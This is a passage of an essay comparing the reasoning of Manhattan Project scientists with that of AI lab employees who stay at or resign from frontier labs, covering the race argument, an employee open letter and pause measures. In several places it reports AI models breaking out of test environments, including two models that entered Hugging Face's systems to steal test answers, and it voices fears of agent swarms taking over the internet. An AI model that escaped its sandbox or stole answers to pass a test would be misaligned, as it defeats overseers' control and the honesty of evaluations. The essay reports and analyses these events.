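Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds, though others, including the physicist Max Born, refused to join the project at all, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*. Rotblat's reason stayed out of the public record for about forty years, so someone else may have left for a similar reason and never said so.

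### Memory, selection and reward

Honest people misremember what they used to think. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When asked later to recall their answers, the students tended to remember giving higher odds than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. Rotblat may show a mild form of this hindsight bias. In 1989 he said it had become clear to him "gradually" that Germany would not make a bomb, but in 1998 he said he had realized as soon as he reached Los Alamos that his fear was groundless.

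People also tend to remember themselves favorably. In 1996 Harry Bahrick and colleagues compared the high school grades that 99 college students remembered with the official records. The students recalled 89 percent of their A grades correctly but only 29 percent of their Ds, and most of the mistakes raised the grade. Scientists may well misremember their part in a weapon in the same way. Edward Teller later remembered being more opposed to using the bomb than his letter of July 1945 suggests.

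The accounts also depend on who was asked. About a hundred scientists worked on the German project, and the British recorded nine of them, plus Laue. Interviewers in the 1980s and 1990s could reach only people who were still alive, and they mostly wanted the famous ones. Seth Neddermeyer reportedly had profound regrets and no longer wished to talk about the bomb, so the interviews may miss some of the people who suffered most. They also miss those who never thought about the matter, and nobody knows which group is larger.

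Confession can also bring credit. After Oppenheimer said that physicists had known sin, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the plutonium bomb, reportedly remarked that people sometimes confess a sin to take credit for it. The remark is known from other people's recollections, which differ in wording. It is shrewd, since someone who admits helping to make something terrible also claims to have made something important. But it is a guess about motive and does not show that the confession was false. Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos and hardly needed to confess to get credit for the bomb.

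The suspicion fits Rotblat less well, because he campaigned against nuclear weapons for some thirty years before he told a story that would have helped his cause. People can also benefit from denying regret, since it can help them keep their friends, their jobs and their pride in their work.

### What makes testimony stronger

A record written at the time is more trustworthy than a later account, as Bagge's diary shows. In August 1945 he complained in it that some of Germany's best physicists had not lifted "a finger" to help separate uranium-235. When he and Diebner published extracts in 1957, they edited the entries to suggest that the Germans had never thought seriously about building a bomb. But records from the time can also be false. The agents who compiled the wartime security file on Rotblat invented conversations.

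Testimony is also more credible when it harms the speaker or puts them at risk. Heisenberg had no reason to tell Hahn that he had never worked out the size of a bomb unless it was true, since it embarrassed him. The Chicago scientists who signed Szilard's petition in July 1945 risked their careers, and their signatures survive, so historians don't need to rely on what they said about themselves forty years later. Weizsäcker's "admission" that the German physicists had not wanted to succeed is less credible because it did him little harm.

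Finally, an account is stronger if it agrees with documents that the speaker did not control. Weizsäcker's account conflicts with his proposal to the weapons bureau. Documents confirm the circumstances Rotblat described, but not his motive. He gave much the same reason in 1985, 1989 and 1998, and in emails shortly before he died, but these are all his own statements. A letter from the autumn of 1944 in which Chadwick gave the real reason would be stronger evidence than all of them.

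## What AI lab staff say about their own work

Rotblat waited about forty years to publish his reasons for leaving Los Alamos. Staff at AI labs often explain their choices on social media while the work is still going on, so historians will depend less on what staff remember later. But these accounts come only from people who chose to speak, and many of them own shares in the companies they describe.

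The testimony is mostly about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended). Many staff fear that the labs will build superintelligence before they know how to align it.

### Three researchers

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a lab builds a model's basic abilities by training it on very large amounts of data. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

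According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He later told the BBC there was "a strong chance" that humanity would end if AI development did not slow soon (The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026)).

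Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

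Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, while Hubinger and Marks stayed. All three thought the danger was serious, so this belief alone cannot explain why only Coxon left.

### "Locked in a race"

Coxon thought staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. This is the race argument, applied to rival companies instead of an enemy.

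Marks gave the same explanation from inside the company and added commercial incentives. Such incentives explain why a company continues its work, but like curiosity at Los Alamos, they don't give anyone else a reason to want that work to continue. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

The race argument depends on the claim that one's own lab is better than its rivals. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable said in an online discussion that they thought doing this work at Anthropic lowered the risk of extinction overall, but that doing it at other labs was probably quite bad for the world. The employee also saw about a 25 percent chance that doing it at Anthropic was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake.

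That is unusually candid, and it may be right about Anthropic. But staff at other labs can say the same of their employers, and at most one lab can be the most responsible. Most employees also know only their own lab from the inside. Coxon had worked at two labs. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better, but he concluded that neither company was acting responsibly.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead (Axios' *Scoop*). The rivals exist, and anyone can use the models they release, but it is harder to know what those rivals would do if Anthropic slowed down.

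Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, rejected this description in a 2025 interview because he thought too many of those involved genuinely wanted to race. If he is right, a lab that promises to stop when the others do may never have to stop, because some of the others don't want to.

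### "It's happening anyway"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, after working there part-time for a decade. He said he left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, not to criticize the company, according to CNN. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from misusing it. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune (2023)).

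Hinton was using the replaceability argument to console himself about research he had already done. His remark does not show that the argument was ever his reason for doing the research, and the word "excuse" suggests that he did not think much of it as a defense. The argument may still be true, since other researchers were working on neural networks and somebody would probably have made similar discoveries eventually. But if they had taken several years longer, governments and safety researchers would have had more time to prepare, so his work could matter even if he was replaceable in the long run.

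Coxon challenged the same reasoning among current lab researchers. He asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He did not say that one resignation would stop a lab. But a researcher who accepts that she would be replaced can still join her colleagues in asking for changes, so the argument does not excuse her from that.

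### Reasons for staying

In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". His own job is to work on the problem that he says has no solution yet. He did not explain in that post why he stayed, and he did not argue that he could influence the company from inside, though these facts would easily support that argument.

Marks wrote that he works on safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will reduce the chance of extinction. He thinks researchers can push AI systems toward behaving well but cannot yet align them reliably. The plan, to the extent one exists, is for AI systems to become good enough at alignment to align the next generation better than people can align today's.

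This plan makes it hard to separate safety research from the race. If a lab needs very capable models to make later models safe, its safety researchers have a reason to want those capable models. Marks could reply that the lab will build them in any case and that somebody should try to align them. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes his justification depend on what the lab would do without him.

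Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward the answers that people prefer (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026)). He later worked on AI safety for the US government. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

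Christiano wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence unless they first found more reliable ways to align it. He has an advantage over the Chicago scientists of 1945 because he sits on the committee that is supposed to hear such warnings. But he has only a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. His influence will be easier to judge from the committee's record than from his appointment.

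The fullest defense of joining a lab comes from a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design its models' character. He thought that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic itself might cause this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined anyway because he thought a frontier lab could do some useful things that nobody else could, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. He felt worse when he imagined the industry without Anthropic. He also thought his own work there could do good even if the company did harm overall.

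He published these views before he started the job, along with his agreement that he could keep writing about AI in his own name. He said that losing that freedom in practice would be a strong reason to leave. If his opinions later move toward his employer's, readers can compare them with what he wrote beforehand, which was not possible for Rotblat's colleagues.

### What would make them leave

Someone who would stay in their job whatever happened is rationalizing, however good their stated reason. Critics of Anthropic raised this with its staff in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, which asked employees to state in advance what evidence would cause them to leave.

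Karnofsky has partly answered the question of when he would pause if he ran an AI company. He said he would not want to be part of building an AI that could do unlimited harm and was showing concrete signs of malice. If he could not tell whether a system was dangerous, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since other companies or governments might follow, or they might laugh and continue the race.

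Karnofsky's stopping point therefore applies only when the evidence is already alarming. In uncertain cases, which are likely to be much more common, his decision again depends on what rivals would do. Even the clearer condition is open to argument. In 2026, models from several developers hacked out of test environments and into real companies' systems, and staff could disagree about whether this showed malice or only recklessness.

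Money may also affect whether people leave. Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have owned any of his shares there outright. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from bad publicity for Anthropic, but he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly, and rules that slowed the whole industry would probably reduce the value of those shares.

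Those who stay have a larger financial interest in the outcome. One Anthropic employee wrote online that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions. He thought he was more biased by his friends, his secure and prestigious job, and the feeling of being in the know. Another participant replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. Both points are plausible, and giving up the shares would not remove the other pressures he listed.

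### The July letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways of "pacing" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

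The letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Marks also signed, and wrote that the letter reflected the wishes of many staff who "desperately want to slow down".

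The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

Signing was therefore much safer than signing Szilard's petition, which the army tried to suppress. An employee who signs a statement alongside the chief executive probably risks little, so the signature is weaker evidence of how much that person would give up. But the request fits the race argument well. People who continue only because their rivals will not stop should want a way for everyone to stop together, and the signers asked for the tools to make that possible.

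Their companies have nonetheless kept building. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Just over a week later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing toward self-improving AI was risky and that he favored both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow down. He also argued that making future AI safe requires more powerful AI. These views are compatible, but a company that holds both can always justify training another model.

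### How many staff agree?

There seems to be no sound survey of what employees of frontier labs believe about their work. The signature count is the nearest substitute. On the evening the letter appeared, Andrew Trask counted the names and compared them with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces his figures:

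| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are poor estimates of how many people share the signers' concerns. The employee totals presumably include people in sales, law and other jobs outside research, and some staff may not have heard about the letter on its first day. Thezvi thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people. Someone can also fear extinction but distrust this proposal. Still, about 96 percent of employees at these companies had not signed by that evening, so the most worried staff cannot simply speak for everyone.

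The 2022 AI Impacts survey asked machine learning researchers in general, not lab staff. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the answers must depend partly on the question's wording or on who answered it. Hubinger's figure is also a personal judgment.

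### Two other resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching AI safety at Anthropic, resigned earlier in 2026. He wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*). He said he had seen this in himself and at Anthropic, and that the organization constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

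Sharma did not say what peril he meant, and Gizmodo mocked his footnote about a "poly-crisis" underpinned by a "meta-crisis". His letter is poor evidence about any particular decision at Anthropic, but it is more useful as testimony about the inside-influence argument, because his job was to make the company safer and he found that its pressures affected him too.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes a passage in which he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that the stakes now required "something much closer to perfection the first time". He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear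 power plants, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning.

Robinson's complaint resembles David Parnas's objection to missile defense software, that waiting to learn from its first failure would be too dangerous. The complaint could hold even if the people who stayed had good intentions. If he is right, careful individuals cannot make up for a company that moves too fast.

### Great benefits, or a sales pitch?

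Some people in the industry justify the work by what it could achieve. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delay would also lead to deaths. This justification doesn't depend on a rival building the technology anyway, or on someone else taking the job, so it would still apply under an international agreement that ended the race. But it supports building powerful AI safely rather than quickly, unless the lives saved by speed outweigh the added risk. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

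Others in the industry reject these fears. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued for years that talk of AI wiping out humanity is unfounded. Researchers who agree with him see no extinction risk to justify. They may also have less reason to post publicly about their consciences, so social media probably makes lab staff look more frightened overall than they are.

*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing." Critics who see the warnings as marketing argue that a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful enough to be worth a great deal of money, and that the fear may also bring regulations that only large companies can afford to follow.

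The timing and the money are good reasons for suspicion, but the theory does not explain well why Coxon gave up his unvested shares and advised his colleagues to demand changes. Hubinger's statement that his employer has no plan is not an obvious sales pitch either. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* describes people inside the companies as "increasingly spooked", based on months of conversations with dozens of them. Their fear can be sincere and still be good publicity for the companies.

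Other critics wanted evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no documents, specific examples or proposals the public could act on. She thought his message still had value because it might encourage other staff to speak. Coxon feared what the companies would do with future systems and was not alleging a past violation, so there may be no documents to show. But he could have described in more detail the pressures he saw and the conditions he wanted his colleagues to demand.

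In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport says he does not believe today's kind of AI can become superintelligent on its own. He thinks the real danger comes from programs that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safeguards, and that the labs could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue. He is angry that people who think they might kill everyone "have no interest in stopping".

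Marks had written that many staff want to slow down, so Newport was unfair to some of them. Newport's point about cost is stronger. If the most dangerous systems bring in little money, commercial pressure is a weak explanation for building them, and the staff's case depends almost entirely on the race. His criticism applies whether or not the danger is real, because he judged the staff by their own beliefs.

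### Fear more than regret

Hinton regretted part of his decades of research. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Christiano mostly talked about what might happen next. Reports of Coxon's resignation do not quote him regretting the three years he spent training models, though his decision to leave the industry suggests he would not repeat them. Robinson criticized OpenAI's methods but not his own work. Sharma came closest to blaming himself, but did not say what he wished he had done differently.

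Fear about the result of present work is more useful than regret about past work, because the person can still change the result. Someone who regrets past work can apologize or try to limit the damage, as Bethe and Galston did. But someone who has this fear and carries on will find it harder to plead ignorance. Feynman said that he hadn't thought, but Hubinger and Marks plainly have, so they will not be able to say later that nobody had raised the question.

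Publishing a warning could also make it easier to continue the work, because an employee who has publicly called it dangerous may feel that he has done his duty. There is no evidence that this happened to anyone named here, and Marks's research may do more good than his resignation would. If the company ignores a warning, what the speaker does next determines whether it was more than a relief to him.

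If the chance of extinction within a decade is a little over 10 percent, people will probably survive the decade. Survival would not show that the fear was foolish, just as the absence of a nuclear war does not show that the risk was small. Hindsight bias may then lead staff to remember being less worried than they were, so their posts from 2026 will be better evidence of what they believed than their memories.

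## How well the historical cases fit AI labs, and what staff can take from them

Some lab employees themselves compare AI with the bomb. In comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement that 1,386 of them have signed, Will Yager of Anthropic likened AI to splitting the atom, and Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works focus on attempts to control the technology, military strategy, international agreements and safety regulation, rather than on why individuals took part in nuclear work.

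### Likenesses

The historical cases most resemble AI labs in the race to build a technology before an adversary does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026). Most of the Los Alamos physicists would have agreed with the same statement about Germany and the atomic bomb.

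The work is also absorbing. Labs do not publish how many hours their staff work, but Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote when signing the statement that new models with markedly greater potential for harm would arrive every couple of weeks. People on that schedule have little time to ask why they are doing the work, as Weisskopf and Feld found at Los Alamos. Prestige also matters, both at Los Alamos and at AI labs. Ted Taylor's ego "went into orbit", and an Anthropic employee listed the feeling of being in the know among the things that might bias him.

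Finally, staff learn of the dangers before the public does, because they see what a model can do before its release. Even they can be surprised. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years working on tests of AI abilities, wrote that the recent pace had shocked him.

### Differences that make rationalizing easier

AI has large ordinary benefits. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Benefits like these can justify work that the hope of a better weapon could not. They also make work easier to rationalize, because an employee with doubts about one project can always truthfully point to something good that AI does.

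The worst harm predicted from AI has not happened, so nobody can see its effects as Morrison saw the bomb's in Hiroshima. Hatz notes that countries do not agree about AI's dangers, although they agreed about the bomb's after 1945. An employee who expects AI to go well may see no clear proof that they are wrong until it is too late.

Many staff also own shares in their employers, whereas the Los Alamos physicists had no stake in the bomb that they could sell. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced a delay to its next model. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently do not always punish caution. Employees who own shares may therefore profit from their company's reputation for safety, which gives them a reason to think well of the company.

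AI labs have several rivals. An Anthropic employee can worry about China if OpenAI stops looking dangerous, or about OpenAI if China falls behind. The Manhattan Project scientists had no rival to replace Germany until the Cold War.

The most important difference may be that AI staff will probably never have an obvious day to reconsider their work, because no event would plainly end the AI race. Germany surrendered on a known date, and anyone at Los Alamos could have asked that week whether to go on. People who did not reconsider then would have been even less likely to do so if Germany had slowly faded as a threat.

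### Differences that make it harder

Lab staff can resign when they like and say why. Security officers kept Rotblat's reason for leaving from his colleagues, but everyone at Anthropic could read Coxon's on the day he gave it. An employee who stays therefore cannot say he had no choice or never heard the case against the work.

Lab employees' freedom to speak out has limits. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the policy after the press exposed it. A lab can still dismiss employees and sue them for revealing trade secrets.

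Staff can also check some of the facts themselves. The scientists at Los Alamos depended on the army for news of the German project, but anyone can test the models that rival labs release. Staff cannot see rivals' unreleased models or know what the Chinese government intends.

### Does the comparison beg the question?

People disagree about whether AI labs are doing something wrong, and a critic can say that comparing a lab with Los Alamos or Haber's institute assumes that they are. Gas and atomic bombs are weapons, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz lists this difference among the standard criticisms of the nuclear analogy, and finds that scholars mostly agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race.

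Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend the analogy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They accept that AI reaches almost every sector, but compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because it could be both essential to a nation's power and a means of mass destruction. Hatz defends it differently, arguing that a comparison can be useful even where the two things differ, for example by showing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

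The historical comparison can help in judging people's reasons without assuming that AI work is harmful. In either setting, someone can take a job for a reason that depends on a fact, then fail to notice when the fact changes. This could happen even on a project to make a vaccine. And some of the labs' own staff, as well as their critics, say that AI might kill everyone.

The critic is still right that hearing the reasons that gas chemists and bomb designers gave repeated at an AI lab does not, by itself, make it likely that the work is wrong. Historians study those scientists' motives because their weapons did such harm. The scientists who developed radar also feared Germany, worked hard and enjoyed the excitement, and few people think they should have stopped.

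### What finding would make a lab stop?

The race argument holds only under certain conditions, so its supporters should be able to say what would make them stop. The three questions for telling a justification from a rationalization can be applied to Amodei's statement of the argument, the fullest from inside a lab.

A 2016 paper he co-wrote shows that he worried about AI's dangers before he founded Anthropic. His explanation of why he stayed in the field anyway dates from 2026, so hindsight may have shaped it.

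It is harder to say whether Amodei would accept the argument from an opponent. A Chinese researcher could argue that America must not build superintelligence first, and could quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as evidence of American intentions. Amodei would presumably answer that an authoritarian government would do worse things with superintelligence. That is plausible, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

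The remaining question is whether his conduct would change if his reason lapsed. His argument depends on at least four assumptions, each of which could turn out to be false:

| Assumption | Finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| A worse party would otherwise get there first | Chinese labs fall years behind, or a verified agreement binds them |
| This lab is more careful than its rivals | Outside evaluators find its practices no better, or it abandons its own commitments |
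| Its example makes other labs safer | Rivals match its speed but not its precautions |
| Developers can make powerful AI safe | Models go on deceiving or attacking people despite the best attempts to train them out of it |

Amodei has publicly written that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change the company's view or who would judge it. The promise could therefore come from a sincere person or from someone who would never find the evidence sufficient.

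In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

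### Six weeks

Amodei's conduct has changed too, though not by much. In the November essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

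Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though it suspects that this is slightly too low (Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

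These judgments are compatible. Six weeks could take away a good part of Anthropic's lead and still hardly affect when somebody builds a dangerous system, because the company's other research and its rivals' work continue.

A second measure may matter more. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this policy would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so the two estimates are not independent. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

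Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have paused anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. Anthropic has begun to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who could check for this.

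The delay is some evidence of good faith, since Anthropic gave up time for its stated reasons, whereas work at Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered. But the delay does not show what would make Anthropic stop. OpenAI provided a clearer example of a finding that stopped work, though only briefly. By its own account, it paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

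Lifland and his colleagues would reverse Amodei's order. They want to pause AI research now, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume, as slowly as possible, only if China seems determined to race regardless. They accept the race argument but want to test its main premise before acting on it.

### Does the argument cause the race?

People who make the race argument treat the rival's effort as a fact they must respond to, but their critics say the response helps create that effort. Writers on AI have made this criticism since at least 2018. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race, whether real or only a story, makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

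Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing toward superintelligence. At least in public, its government does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to get there first, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has let Nvidia sell China some advanced chips. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the existing race as one between mostly American companies. Some of the people who talk most about China also gain from doing so. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the language of an arms race has already led American politicians to give up regulation at home.

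In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign of a secret project and urged Stalin to start one. Soviet spies had also reported on the Western work, so his letter was not the only cause of the Soviet project.

The history of AI partly supports the charge. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that Google, other American companies and Chinese investors put very large sums into such models only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. As with Hinton's research, a delay could have mattered even if others would eventually have built them.

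Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts the best staff and shames or tempts its rivals into copying its precautions. He thinks this works best when that company is in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into the race to advance AI as well as the race to the top, and that even its best standards are far too low.

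The best defense of staying in the AI race is that the rivals exist now, whoever started it. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a Chinese company could build a dangerous system without meaning to race anyone. A person who helped start a race may still have good reason to stay in it, but can't use the race to justify starting it.

Arithmetic can make the disagreement more exact. Suppose that things go well with probability *a* if a careful lab reaches superintelligence first, and with probability *b* if another lab does. The careful lab wins with probability *q* if it competes. By competing it speeds everyone up, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by *c*. Competing is then better than dropping out only if

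*q*(*a* − *b*) > *c*.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested 80 percent for *a* and 60 percent for *b*. If the careful lab has a one in three chance of winning, competing adds about 7 percentage points, but it is the wrong choice if the lab's presence speeds up the field enough to lose more than that. Nobody has measured *c* or *a* − *b*. The commenter left out *c*, as do many versions of the race argument, while critics of the labs tend to leave out *a* − *b*.

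It would help to know whether rivals would slow down too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. This weakens the claim that nobody else will slow down, at least among American companies. Karpf adds that Anthropic is winning the race, and a leader may have less to lose from a rule that holds everyone to the same pace.

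### The case for staying and the case for leaving

An employee's decision differs from the company's. The case for staying is strongest for a safety researcher who publishes her work. If other labs adopt her methods, she raises *b* as well as *a*, so her work does good whoever wins. She needs access to the newest models, which few places outside the labs can offer. Amodei calls these models a gold mine for learning how alignment fails. If she leaves, her replacement may care less about safety, or the company may not replace her.

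She may also have some power over her employer. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they rejected know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If labs compete for staff in this way, staff can get precautions by insisting on them. An employee who stays can also tell an evaluator what to look for, or expose a false promise.

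The case for leaving is strongest for someone who works on making models more capable only because of the race between labs. Her work raises her lab's chance of winning but also speeds up the field, and she cannot tell which effect is larger. If she leaves, she can speak without an employer having a stake in what she says, or work for a government or an outside evaluator, where few people have worked inside a lab. Her departure may also make it easier for colleagues with similar doubts to leave.

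Safety researchers also have reasons to leave. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise total risk, because companies become willing to release less mature systems sooner. A researcher may find that her company uses her work mainly to reassure customers and regulators. Even good work may do little if nobody with power over the company listens to her.

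Neither case holds for everybody. A safety researcher who is hard to replace and speaks up when it matters has a better reason to stay than one who stays silent. An engineer who believes that AI will do great good at little risk needs none of these arguments, though she should know why her colleagues disagree.

### Practices for staff

Whichever they choose, employees can guard against the failures that scientists later described.

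Feynman forgot why he had joined. To avoid this, an employee can write a dated note when she takes the job, recording her reasons and what would make her leave. The conditions for leaving need to be specific, such as "if the company ends outside evaluators' access", because she could always put off deciding whether the company has "become irresponsible". In 1992 the psychologists Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested ways to stop people from putting more money into a disappointing product. One that worked was setting in advance a minimum target below which they would change course. The participants were students with little at stake, and nobody has tested the method on people who build weapons or AI.

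An employee also needs to reread the page on dates she chooses herself, because AI is unlikely to have a day like Germany's surrender. Each time, she should check the four assumptions behind the race argument. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress made the Manhattan Project less cautious, and that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the same way. It proposes that a government project track, among other things, how much electricity Chinese data centers use. An employee cannot do that, but she can ask her managers how far behind they think their rivals are, and what evidence they have.

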